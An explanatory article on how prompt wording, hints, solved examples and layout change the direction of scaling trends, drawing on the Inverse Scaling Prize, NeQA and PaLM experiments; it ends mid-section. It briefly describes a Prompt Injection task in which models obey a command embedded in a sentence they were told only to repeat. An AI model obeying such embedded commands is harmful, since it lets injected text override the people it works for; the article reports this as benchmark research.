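# How prompts change the direction of scaling trends in language models

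## What a scaling trend measures and what a prompt contains

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of the progress in these models has come from making them bigger, and on most tests a bigger model scores higher than a smaller one of the same family. On some tests the bigger model scores lower, which researchers call inverse scaling. The prompt, which is the text that a user or experimenter gives the model to continue, can affect whether a test shows inverse scaling.

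On a task called Into the Unknown, changing the prompt reversed the scaling trend. Each question gives a short story and asks which of two further facts would help explain what a character did. In one story, Eric buys everything he needs for fish tacos but then grills the fish instead. One fact repeats what the story already implies (Eric had all the ingredients), and the other is new (a guest has a gluten allergy). Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the task to four sizes of PaLM, a family of models from Google. They first used the default prompt, meaning the one a task was first published with or the one people ordinarily use with a model. The smallest PaLM, with 1 billion parameters, chose the right fact 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The largest, with 540 billion, chose it 36.7% of the time. When they put one solved example,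 with its reasoning written out, before every question, the scores rose with size from 47.4% to 83.4%. The same example without the reasoning did not have this effect.

### Model scale and pretraining loss

Model scale means either the number of parameters, which are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, or the amount of compute (arithmetic operations) used in training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or word fragment of the training text. This gives $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. By this rule, the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train.

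Training compute doesn't always rise in proportion to parameter count. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and its Gopher has 280 billion, yet training Chinchilla took slightly more compute because it used about four times as much text. The smallest PaLM model, with 1 billion parameters, was trained on only 40 billion tokens, so the next size up has 8 times as many parameters but took about 150 times as much compute to train.

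Pretraining, the long first stage of training, pushes down a single quantity, the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a great many tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss follows a power law. For models with enough data it is

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

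where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. That is a small gain, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times more parameters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. The law mattered because it held over six orders of magnitude in model size, so that developers could train cheap small models and predict the loss of an expensive large one.

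Later work usually adds a floor and splits the rest of the loss in two:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets $E$ as loss that no amount of scale removes, the second term as error from a model too small to represent what the text contains, and the third as error from too little text. Both error terms shrink steadily as models and datasets grow. The law is a fit to measurements, and fitting it to small models takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could not see the law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only 4 training configurations per size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

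### Why accuracy on one task need not follow

Experimenters mostly score answers in one of two ways. In option-probability scoring, the model's answer is the choice it gives the highest probability. In exact-match scoring, the model writes freely, and the answer extracted from its text must match the correct one.

With option-probability scoring, a model's score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the right answer of a four-option question. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model scores a point. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model scores nothing, even though the loss on the right answer is the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect and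 measures how much less predictable it makes performance. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options summed to one reduced that share to 40%, and accuracy correlated with compute even more weakly.

This explains why accuracy can fluctuate, but not why it would fall steadily. A steady fall requires some wrong option to become more likely relative to the right one as models grow. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the training objective, which rewards predicting what people write. The likely continuation is usually also the correct answer, but the two differ when a prompt asks for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow" that ends in "heavy". A model that is better at predicting human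 text may be more likely to write "fonder" instead.

Irregular trends are common even on standard benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back over 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. They also found a commonsense quiz on which one research team's models improved cleanly while another team's rose and fell. The two teams had used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer options, so the comparison cannot pin the change on the format. (Their horizontal axis is pretraining loss rather than model size, so the 39% carries over to trends in size only roughly.)

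### The five shapes

A scaling trend is how the score on one task changes as model scale grows while the prompt and the scoring rule stay the same. A new prompt therefore produces a new trend, and *Into the Unknown* reports several for PaLM. The invented scores below, in percent on a two-option task, show the five shapes of trend.

| Shape | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50 | 58 | 69 | 84 |
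| Inverse | 50 | 45 | 38 | 31 |
| Flat | 51 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| U-shaped | 50 | 41 | 33 | 72 |
| Inverted-U | 50 | 67 | 74 | 46 |

Guessing on a two-option task gives an accuracy of about 50%, so a model that scores 31% prefers the wrong option fairly consistently. A flat trend is ambiguous unless the accuracy is also given, since a model family stuck at 50% and one already at 99% both have flat trends.

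The shape of a trend depends on which models the experimenter had. Without the last column, the U-shaped row would look like inverse scaling and the inverted-U row like positive scaling. The labels also involve some judgement. Wei and colleagues label the default trend on Into the Unknown as inverse, although the score rises from 36.0% to 36.7% at the last step. They label another task U-shaped, although the largest PaLM model still scores lower on it (40.0%) than the smallest (43.7%).

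### The parts of a prompt

That other task is NeQA, a set of ordinary quiz questions with a "not" inserted. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested these questions in several forms, which makes NeQA a useful example of what can vary in a prompt. The table uses an invented question of the same kind, whose right answer is "hammer". A slash marks a line break.

| Part that varies | The question in that form |
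|---|---|
| Nothing added | A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / Answer: |
| Instruction | Choose the option that makes the sentence true. / A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / Answer: |
| Hint | If the sentence has a "not" in it, choose the option that would be wrong without the "not". / A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / Answer: |
| Layout | Options: (1) hammer (2) fish / Which of these is a trout not a kind of? / Answer: |
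| Demonstration | A violin is not a kind of: A. cloud B. instrument / Answer: A / A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / Answer: |
| Reasoning, by instruction | A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / Answer: Let's think step by step. |
| Reasoning, by worked demonstration | A violin is not a kind of: A. cloud B. instrument / Answer: A violin is an instrument, so without the "not" it would be B. With the "not" it is A. / A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / Answer: |
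| Answer format | A trout is not a kind of: A. fish B. hammer / End your reply with "The answer is" and one letter. |

A zero-shot prompt poses the question without solved examples, though it may include an instruction or a hint. A demonstration is a solved example in the prompt, and a *k*-shot prompt contains *k* of them. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Experimenters elicit it by asking for it or by including demonstrations that contain such reasoning.

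The forms of prompt differ in how much of the solution they contain. A bare instruction contains almost none of it, while the hint states the rule for turning the easy answer into the right one. The worked demonstrations of Zhang and colleagues go further and lay out a procedure, which is to answer the question without its negation and then choose the other option. A higher score under such a prompt may come from an ability the model already had or from a method the experimenter supplied, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

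Changing one part of the setup often means changing another. Wei and colleagues scored the default prompt by option probability, but a model that writes out its reasoning must be scored by exact match. The two PaLM trends on Into the Unknown therefore differ in scoring rule as well as in prompt.

All this is called elicitation, which means anything done at test time, or by light further training, to draw an ability out of a model. Researchers who have tried several prompts can also plot the highest score from any prompt at each model scale, which gives a best-prompt curve. For PaLM on Into the Unknown, with the four prompts that Wei's team tried, the scores on this curve are 52.2%, 54.6%, 60.4% and 83.4%. The first comes from a plain demonstration and the other three from the worked one.

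### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Into the Unknown and NeQA both come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to collect tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted datasets of at least 300 examples, with results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the trends weren't specific to GPT-3.

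The contest drew 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. Eleven won third prizes. The organisers gave no second or grand prize, partly because many tasks did not show convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. Entrants were looking for inverse scaling, so the number of winners does not indicate how common it is.

A dataset with wrong labels would easily win such a contest, because better models would match its labels less often. To check the labels, crowd workers answered a random sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task. Their answers agreed with the submitted labels on every sampled question in seven tasks and on at least 98% in the other four.

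The organisers sorted the winners by four proposed causes:

- **Strong prior.** The model falls back on sequences or meanings it absorbed in training when the prompt asks for something else.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The training text contains human mistakes, and a model that predicts text better also reproduces the mistakes better.
- **Distractor task.** An easier task resembles the intended one and gives a different answer. Mid-sized models can do the easier task and not yet the intended one.
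- **Misleading demonstrations.** The solved examples in the prompt are correct but also fit a simpler, wrong rule.

| Task | What the model should do, and the typical wrong answer | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, slips included; it corrects the slip | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different, specified word; it gives the usual ending | Strong prior |
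| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462; it uses the old meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command; it obeys the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept the valid argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P"; it rejects it | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break an alternating pattern at the last symbol; it continues the pattern | Distractor task |
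| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not"; it answers as if the "not" were absent | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures; it rounds to that many decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds something useful; it chooses one the story already contains | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and stakes; it judges by whether the bettor won | Misleading demonstrations |
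| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation after ten solved ones; it copies the most recent answer | Misleading demonstrations |

Ten of the tasks are scored by accuracy. The exception, Prompt Injection, is scored by the loss on the correct continuation, so a higher score on it is worse.

The four causes are hypotheses, and they overlap. Continuing a pattern against instructions could equally be classed as a strong prior or a distractor task, and Wei and colleagues later described all eleven tasks as a true task paired with a distractor.

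Most of the models in these experiments were base models from 2020 to 2023, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The experiments also included a few fine-tuned series and, on five of the tasks, GPT-4. GPT-4 was already close to perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown, but it scored below chance on Memo Trap. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to what 2026 systems can do. The tasks are still useful as experiments on prompting, because researchers tested whole families of models on the same questions, with checked labels, under a series of prompts.

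## Instructions, hints and wording

A prompt changes the direction of a scaling trend only if it helps models of some sizes more than others. An instruction that added ten points to every model's score would raise the whole line without changing its slope. Seeing which model sizes improved and which got worse helps explain how a hint or rewording reverses a trend. NeQA allows this comparison because Zhang and colleagues gave the same 100 questions to four families of models under four prompts.

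### The NeQA questions

NeQA has 1,718 questions made from two older datasets. Of these, 1,218 come from NegatedLAMA, a collection of short factual prompts with negated versions. A typical entry has an original question ("Child wants?"), its negation ("Child does not want?"), the correct answer to the original ("love") and a wrong answer to the original ("marriage"). Zhang and colleagues used the negated question and offered both answers as options, which makes "marriage" the correct choice.

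The other 500 come from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. For these, they wrote rules that negate an action verb ("does not cause"), a linking verb ("isn't"), a modal verb ("cannot") or a conjunction ("not because"). One more rule adds a negative prefix ("unable"), and a final one adds an instruction to choose the wrong answer. The linking verb rule, for example, changed "Pushing on a pedal is an example of" to "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of", so the right answer changed from "force" to "speed". They checked the questions by hand and balanced the labels so that A and B are right equally often.

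Because of this construction, a model that knows the fact but overlooks the "not" picks the wrong option. A score far below 50% is therefore a sign that the model knows the facts but misses the negation. The correct option is often a word from an unrelated category. For example, one question asks what the capital of Azerbaijan is not, and the options are "baku" and "kidnapped". In a side test with GPT-3, making the correct option more or less plausible had little effect on the trend.

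To make the trends easy to see, Zhang and colleagues kept 944 questions from the parts of NeQA where larger GPT-3 models clearly did better on the original, un-negated versions, then drew the 100 test questions from those. On two of the parts they left out, larger GPT-3 models did not do much better on the original questions or much worse on the negated ones. The slopes below are therefore probably steeper than the full dataset would give.

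### Four prompts and four model families

The zero-shot prompt starts with an introduction to multiple-choice questions about common sense, then gives the question in this format (slashes mark line breaks): "Question: Child does not want? / A. love / B. marriage / Answer:". After the introduction, the version with a hint adds one sentence saying that, if the question contains a negation, "we should choose the wrong answer to the original question".

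The few-shot prompt places solved negated questions before the new one, without explanations. The paper gives scores for this prompt but not its text, so the number of demonstrations is unclear. The few-shot prompt with CoT has three worked demonstrations, which answer the question without the negation and then switch to the other answer. The first is about whether a cat with a below-average body temperature isn't in "danger" or isn't in "safe ranges". The other two are about a barometer and coral.

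Zhang and colleagues scored answers under the zero-shot and hint prompts by option probability, so a model given the hint must answer the original question and flip the answer without writing anything down. Under the CoT prompt, where they scored answers by exact match, the model writes out both steps.

These are the scores for GPT-3, in percent:

| Prompt | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
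| Zero-shot | 54 | 54 | 36 | 33 | Inverse |
| Zero-shot with hint | 55 | 47 | 35 | 51 | U-shaped |
| Few-shot | 51 | 55 | 51 | 22 | Inverse |
| Few-shot with CoT | 48 | 48 | 53 | 65 | Positive |

Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the hint changed the four scores by +1, −7, −1 and +18 points. Nearly all of the benefit went to the largest model. This gain turned the falling trend into a U shape, but only brought that model back to the level of guessing. The CoT prompt changed the scores by −6, −6, +17 and +32 points. Most of the trend's reversal comes from the gains of the two larger models, but the slightly lower scores of the small models also steepen the line.

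The next table covers the other three families, each from its smallest model to its largest. The GPT-3 Text Series models are OpenAI models with further training on instructions, and the table includes them from text-babbage-001 upward.

| Family | Zero-shot | Hint | Few-shot | Few-shot with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Text Series (babbage, curie, davinci-001, -002, -003) | 53, 48, 31, 56, 71 (U) | 51, 48, 49, 88, 86 (U) | 44, 45, 9, 79, 80 (U) | 45, 47, 89, 98, 98 (positive) |
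| Cohere (0.4B, 6.1B, 13.1B, 52.4B) | 44, 44, 38, 38 (inverse) | 40, 39, 44, 43 (U) | 51, 52, 8, 8 (inverse) | 47, 47, 75, 75 (positive) |
| Jurassic-1 (7.5B, 17B, 178B) | 59, 49, 49 (inverse) | 58, 48, 44 (inverse) | 52, 39, 45 (U) | 49, 53, 51 (positive) |

The last three models in the Text Series are all versions of davinci with different training, and OpenAI did not publish their sizes. The recovery from 31% to 71% under the zero-shot prompt therefore comes from training methods at least as much as from model scale.

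From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger prompts, meaning those that give the model more information, move the trend from inverse to U-shaped to positive. GPT-3's results fit this well except under the plain few-shot prompt, and Cohere's fit more loosely. Cohere's U-shape under the hint depends on a drop from 40% to 39%, which is well within sampling error on 100 questions.

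Plain demonstrations are the clearest exception. They contain more information than a bare question, yet they lowered the score of GPT-3's largest model from 33% to 22%, Cohere's from 38% to 8% and text-davinci-001's from 31% to 9%. At 8%, Cohere's model was answering the un-negated question almost every time. Jurassic-1 also breaks the order. The hint left its trend inverse and slightly lowered its largest model's score, while plain demonstrations made the trend U-shaped. Its positive trend under CoT runs from 49% to 51%, which I'd call flat.

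The hint and the CoT prompt both state the rule for handling a negation, whereas plain demonstrations leave the model to infer it. This difference fits the results better than the amount of information in each prompt does. However, it is an after-the-fact interpretation of four model families, and it does not account for Jurassic-1.

### Rewording the hint and the question

In informal tests, Zhang and colleagues found that swapping words or paraphrasing the prompt left the shapes of the trends similar, as we would expect if a hint works through the information it carries. A larger change, adding a sentence to the hint that listed "isn't", "is not", "not because" and "do not" as strong signs of negation, turned GPT-3's curve from inverse to a weak U. CoT prompts with an intermediate amount of detail gave shapes between the U of the hint and the clear rise of the full worked demonstrations.

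The evidence is thin because the paper has no scores for these variants and no count of the paraphrases. The baseline is also puzzling, since GPT-3 with the plain hint is already classed as U-shaped in the main results. The list of signs may have improved a different version of the hint from the one in the table.

The wording of the question also affects the scaling trend. With zero-shot GPT-3, questions negated by a prefix such as "un-" or by a modal verb such as "cannot" showed no clear inverse scaling. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because such negations replace a word instead of adding a separate "not", but they did not test this explanation. Inverse scaling became stronger when they put the tempting answer before the question, as in "Apple? iPhone is not made by", even though the added text contained no instruction.

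### The dispute over the Prize prompts

If a hint can reverse a trend, a comparison between old and new models is fair only when both get the same prompt. This became an issue with the first version of *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, which covered the four winning tasks from the first round of the Inverse Scaling Prize. Wei and colleagues reported that scaling became U-shaped on three of the four once they added the largest PaLM model.

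Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that the PaLM tests used different prompts from the contest. Some tasks that had no examples in the contest now came with one, which he thought was probably a very large hint. Another task now had fewer demonstrations, even though a misleading pattern in the demonstrations had caused the inverse scaling. PaLM's better scores could therefore come from easier prompts as well as from a larger model, so comparing them with the older models' scores was not valid.

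In the second version, Wei and colleagues went back to the contest's exact prompts and scoring, a change they credited to Perez's feedback. The number of U-shaped tasks fell from three to two. Perez said he was happy with the new setup and found the two remaining U-shapes somewhat surprising because the earlier models' performance had declined so consistently.

A separate experiment also used a set of altered prompts. Both columns below give percentages for PaLM at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, without written reasoning.

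| Task | Contest's prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46, 21, 29, 88 (10 demonstrations) | 50, 22, 33, 100 (3 demonstrations) |
| Resisting Correction, then called Quote Repetition | 97, 86, 81, 100 (2 demonstrations) | 97, 86, 81, 100 (2 demonstrations) |
| NeQA | 43, 46, 45, 40 (none) | 54, 54, 23, 60 (3 demonstrations) |
| Redefine | 82, 79, 69, 48 (none) | 45, 51, 52, 45 (1 demonstration) |

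Perez's point about added examples is well supported. On NeQA, the altered prompt produced a deep U-shaped curve, while the contest's prompt produced a slight decline. A later version of the paper relabelled the contest-prompt trend as U-shaped too. Using fewer demonstrations on Hindsight Neglect mattered less, since the curve has the same shape either way.

Redefine shows that a trend can change direction without any improvement in the largest model. The altered prompt removed a steep decline by lowering the smallest model's score from 82% to 45%. On one of the eight subtasks, which treats a plus sign as a digit, the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 34%. Someone who saw only the shapes of the trends might think the example had helped the large model apply the new meanings of the symbols instead of the usual ones.

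The altered prompts also differed in other ways. They listed the answer options in the question and asked for the phrase "the answer is", and responses were scored by exact match instead of option probabilities. The experiment therefore can't show how much of each change came from the examples.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the term "inverse scaling task" is "under-specified" and suggested speaking of inverse scaling for a particular pair of task and prompt. Perez's objection relies on the same idea, since it treats a task with a different prompt as a different task.

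A task's scaling label can also change for reasons other than the prompt. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues list it as one of the earliest tasks with inverse scaling, while Wei and colleagues list it as U-shaped based on results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. These labels come from separate experiments, so they aren't evidence that a different prompt reversed the trend.

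### Separators, option labels and order

Unlike hints and examples, layout, such as the choice between a colon and a dash, gives the model no information about the task, so ideally it would not affect the trend. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts by varying separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. For each task, they sampled 10 layouts, kept the instruction and demonstrations the same, and measured the spread (the gap between the best and worst accuracy).

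The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Layout alone also sometimes determines the direction of a trend between two sizes of the same model family. When one of the 13-billion and 70-billion LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

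Whether the problem shrinks as models grow is less clear. The strongest evidence that it does comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who examined 50 open models. Their measure concerns what happens inside the calculation of an answer. They hide the words of a question in every combination and record how the model's log-odds for the right answer change. From this they work out an effect $I_S$ for each group of words $S$, meaning what those words contribute jointly. They then compare the effects under two templates, $T$ and $\hat{T}$, that differ only in details such as capital letters:

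$$\frac{|I_S(T)-I_S(\hat{T})|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|I_S(T)|+|I_S(\hat{T})|\right)}$$

This measure is 0 when a group has the same effect under both templates and 2 when its effect changes sign. Within each series, the average over the groups with sizeable effects fell as model size increased, but even the lowest average, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model, was 1.268. The highest was 1.752. The measure is associated with how consistent a model's answers are, but the effects often changed a lot even when the answer stayed the same, so a fall in the measure is weaker evidence about accuracy than it first appears.

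Two other comparisons also favour larger models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received system prompts as plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the format than GPT-3.5, but the format still affected it. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on questionnaires for language models, reports that all nine models in an earlier study favoured an answer option more when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times more often when it was last than when it was first. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B were more robust overall to changes in the questionnaire. Survey questions have no correct answer, so the questionnaire results show how consistent the models are, not how accurate.

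Studies that measure accuracy directly are much more mixed. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the demonstrations, testing 30 options. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that answer questions about images. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues on how much Llama-2-chat's performance varies across prompts.

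Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. Their prompts varied in wording and instruction order, and one added three demonstrations, so the spread in their results reflects more than layout. The table gives their results for ARC-Challenge.

| Source | Measure | Smaller model to larger model |
|---|---|---|
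| Su and colleagues | Spread on a commonsense quiz, in points | Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B: 29.1 to 40 |
| *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* | Variation in accuracy on image questions, in points | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 32B: 7.1 to 2.6; Gemma-3, smaller model to 27B: 3.9 to 5.9 |
| *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* | Standard deviation across prompts | Llama-2-chat, 7B to 70B: 0.133 to 0.156 |
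| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Spread on ARC-Challenge, in points | Gemma-3, 1B to 4B: 17.6 to 37.0; Llama-3.2, 1B to 3B: 9.8 to 9.8; Qwen-2.5, 3.1B to 7.6B: 5.4 to 4.8 |

Across all ten models, Karmakar and Chatterjee found rank correlations between size and spread ranging from −0.24 to 0.47 on their five benchmarks. None was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few models. Within families, the larger Gemma model had a wider spread on all five benchmarks, while the larger Qwen model had a narrower spread on three.

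Part of the disagreement probably comes from the spread, which depends on the single worst prompt. A model with a high usual score can lose more accuracy on that prompt than one that is close to guessing. For example, Su and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU ranged from 78.6% with "@" between the demonstrations to 33.0% with "?", although the average over all the characters was 69.3%. Their reported standard deviation implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A separator picked at random would usually have had a much smaller effect.

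Some scoring methods also exaggerate the effect of wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts when scored by option probabilities, but only half a point when another language model judged its written answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that differences in accuracy across 140,000 responses from four models depended strongly on whether the scoring program could read the answer.

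Even with better scoring, models remain somewhat sensitive to the prompt. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, and correctness was the same under all 12 prompts for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. The four open models in the study were roughly similar in size, so it does not show whether larger models are less sensitive.

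A change in prompt layout is more likely to reverse a shallow trend than a steep one. GPT-3's zero-shot decline on NeQA is 21 points, nearly three times the median spread that Sclar and colleagues measured on other models and tasks, so an ordinary change of separator would be unlikely to reverse it. PaLM's decline on the same task, from 43% to 40%, is small enough that such a change could easily reverse it.

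## Solved examples in the prompt

Plain demonstrations made the decline on NeQA steeper for GPT-3 and Cohere's models. On most of the other Prize tasks, a solved example helped the largest PaLM model, and it changed the shape of every trend that still counted as inverse. But the effect depends heavily on which example the model gets, and some demonstrations with correct answers cause a decline.

### One demonstration on PaLM

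With the default prompts, PaLM still showed inverse scaling on four of the eleven Prize tasks. Wei and colleagues then repeated the tests with a one-shot dataset released by the Prize organisers. Before the default prompt for each test question, the dataset adds another question chosen at random from the same task, with its correct answer. The scoring rule stayed the same, so any change in the trend comes from the prompt.

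The table gives the results for PaLM at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scores are in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where they are losses and lower is better.

| Task | Default prompt | One random demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 (inverse) | 2.7, 1.4, 7.1, 24.4 (U-shaped) |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4, 49.6, 36.0, 36.7 (inverse) | 49.3, 50.8, 24.3, 47.9 (U-shaped) |
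| Redefine | 71.5, 64.7, 56.7, 44.1 (inverse) | 64.8, 68.2, 67.1, 69.1 (flat) |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3, 1.8, 2.2, 1.7 (inverse) | 0.1, 0.8, 1.2, 0.4 (U-shaped) |

Redefine is the clearest improvement. The demonstration changed its four scores by −6.7, +3.5, +10.4 and +25.0 points, so the trend levelled off mainly because the larger models got better. (An earlier version of the paper reported that Redefine stayed inverse with one demonstration, but this was due to an error in the Prize dataset.)

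The three U-shaped trends are weaker than the label implies. On Into the Unknown, the demonstration raised the largest model's score by 11 points but lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's by 12, so the U shape comes partly from a deeper dip. The largest model still scored 47.9%, slightly below guessing. On Pattern Match Suppression, its score rose from 0.1% to 24.4%, still far below the 50% that guessing would give. On Prompt Injection, the loss already improved from 2.2 to 1.7 at the last step up in model size under the default prompt. The demonstration made that recovery larger, so the change of label reflects only a difference of degree.

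"One demonstration" is also unusual on Prompt Injection because the default prompt already contains several solved examples, in which the model repeats or capitalises ordinary sentences. The added demonstration is a complete copy of such a prompt, including a final sentence that contains a command, followed by the correct continuation. It therefore shows the model how to handle an embedded command, which the default examples do not.

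Averaged over the ten tasks scored by accuracy, the random demonstration changed PaLM's scores by −0.5, +2.4, +2.4 and +9.0 points from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models must benefit more in this way for a falling trend to tilt upward, but they did not on every task. On Modus Tollens, the demonstration lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 57.7% to 12.6% and the largest model's from 76.0% to 50.5%. These drops are odd because the right answer to every question in that dataset is "Yes" and the demonstration always ended in "Yes", so a model that copied that answer would have scored 100%.

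### Random and fixed demonstrations

Wei and colleagues also tested the models with the same handwritten demonstration before every question, as a fair comparison for their chain-of-thought prompts, which added reasoning to that demonstration. On Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection, each scaling curve had the same shape with the fixed demonstration as with random ones, but on other tasks the choice of demonstration mattered a lot.

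| Task | Random demonstrations | One fixed demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 2.7, 1.4, 7.1, 24.4 | 2.8, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0, 0.0, 12.6, 50.5 | 100.0, 0.0, 12.5, 78.4 |
| Memo Trap | 55.9, 38.3, 44.1, 57.8 | 55.1, 53.1, 69.7, 65.9 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 8.1, 24.4, 43.5, 89.6 | 7.4, 16.9, 36.8, 79.3 |

On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% with random examples but 0.2% with the fixed example, and the trend with the fixed example remained inverse. The paper's claim that a single demonstration makes all the inverse tasks U-shaped or flat therefore holds only for the random examples.

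The fixed example may explain the gap. It shows six asterisks followed by five at-signs, so the correct unpredictable ending is a switch back to an asterisk. A typical test question alternates A, B, A, B, A, and its correct ending is another A. A model that learned from the example to switch symbols would get the test question wrong. This is only a guess, since the paper does not explain the gap, and the score was already near zero with the default prompt.

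A fixed example sometimes works better than random ones. On Modus Tollens, the largest model scored 28 points higher with the fixed example, and on Memo Trap the fixed example removed most of the dip in the middle of the curve. Random examples still give a better estimate of what a typical example does, because they average over many different demonstrations, while a result from one fixed example may mostly reflect that example's peculiarities.

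Developers still have to choose which solved examples to use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model trained only to predict text, says that the quality and length of the examples substantially changed the model's reasoning scores. The model's developers picked examples that gave strong results on several models.

### Up to 72 demonstrations

McKenzie and colleagues, who organised the Prize, tested whether more examples would help. They used between 1 and 72 demonstrations, or as many as fitted into the longest prompt that a model accepts. They tested Anthropic's pretrained models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, but tested the DeepMind models only on tasks from the contest's second round. They present the results as graphs and describe the directions of the trends in words, without a table of scores.

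They report that extra demonstrations improved the trends on most tasks, turning inverse scaling into U-shaped or positive scaling. They name Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens. On Hindsight Neglect and Memo Trap with Anthropic's models, and on Redefine with Gopher, the demonstrations raised the score at every model size, but the trend still fell or turned down at the largest sizes.

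In one experiment, demonstrations made all the tested models worse at Sig Figs, a task about rounding to significant figures. In another, one random demonstration raised the largest PaLM model's score from 59.9% to 74.2% and the 62-billion-parameter model's from 26.8% to 34.5%. The experiments used different model families and different numbers of demonstrations, so they can't show which difference explains the opposite results.

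Adding examples can also help up to a point and then hurt. On Resisting Correction, where the model must copy a sentence without fixing its errors, scores in all three model families improved as the organisers added demonstrations, then got worse at the two largest numbers. A trend measured with 5 demonstrations may therefore differ from one measured with 50, even when all the examples come from the same dataset.

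### Correct demonstrations that fit a wrong rule

Four of the Prize tasks have demonstrations built into their default prompts. In two of these, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, the demonstrations make the task hard. Their answers are all correct, but a simpler rule than the intended one gives the same answers.

In Hindsight Neglect, a language model must judge whether someone made the right decision in taking a bet. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. The prompt contains ten solved bets followed by a new one. This table shows two of the solved bets and the final question from the published example.

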